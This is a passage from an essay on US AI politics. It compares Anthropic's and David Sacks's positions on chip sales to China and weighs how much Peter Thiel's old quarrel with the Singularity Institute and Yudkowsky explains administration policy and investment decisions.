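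Anthropic takes a harder line than Sacks on selling AI chips to China. Sacks has defended some sales, arguing that American companies should supply the world's AI systems and keep Chinese customers dependent on them. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and in January 2026 he compared selling them there to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chip controls would preserve America's lead, which Amodei hopes to use to gain time for work on safety. They would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company again has both commercial and principled reasons for its position.

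### How much does the old quarrel explain?

Thiel's history with the Singularity Institute explains whom he attacks and the language he uses. Few other investors would cite Yudkowsky as an example of the Antichrist, or care what Berkeley rationalists believed in 2005. His history there may also have made his allies quicker to suspect a movement's influence behind any warning about AI, although Sacks and Vance have moved in the same circles long enough to form that suspicion on their own.

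It explains government policy much less well. The administration's main arguments are that regulation protects large companies and that China will not wait. Both arguments would exist even if Thiel had never met Yudkowsky, and Andreessen, who was never MIRI's patron, makes them at least as forcefully. The dispute over Claude's military uses concerned surveillance and weapons, not MIRI's fears about superintelligence.

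The quarrel seems to have almost no effect on business. Founders Fund invested in Anthropic when the company's links to effective altruism were well known, and Anthropic took the money after Thiel had called Yudkowsky and Bostrom legionnaires of the Antichrist. Both sides evidently cared more about a good investment than about the quarrel. Personal history could matter more if Vance runs for president in 2028 and needs Thiel's money again. Vance would then have to choose between a donor who rejects any pause in AI development and conservative voters who are increasingly afraid of AI.
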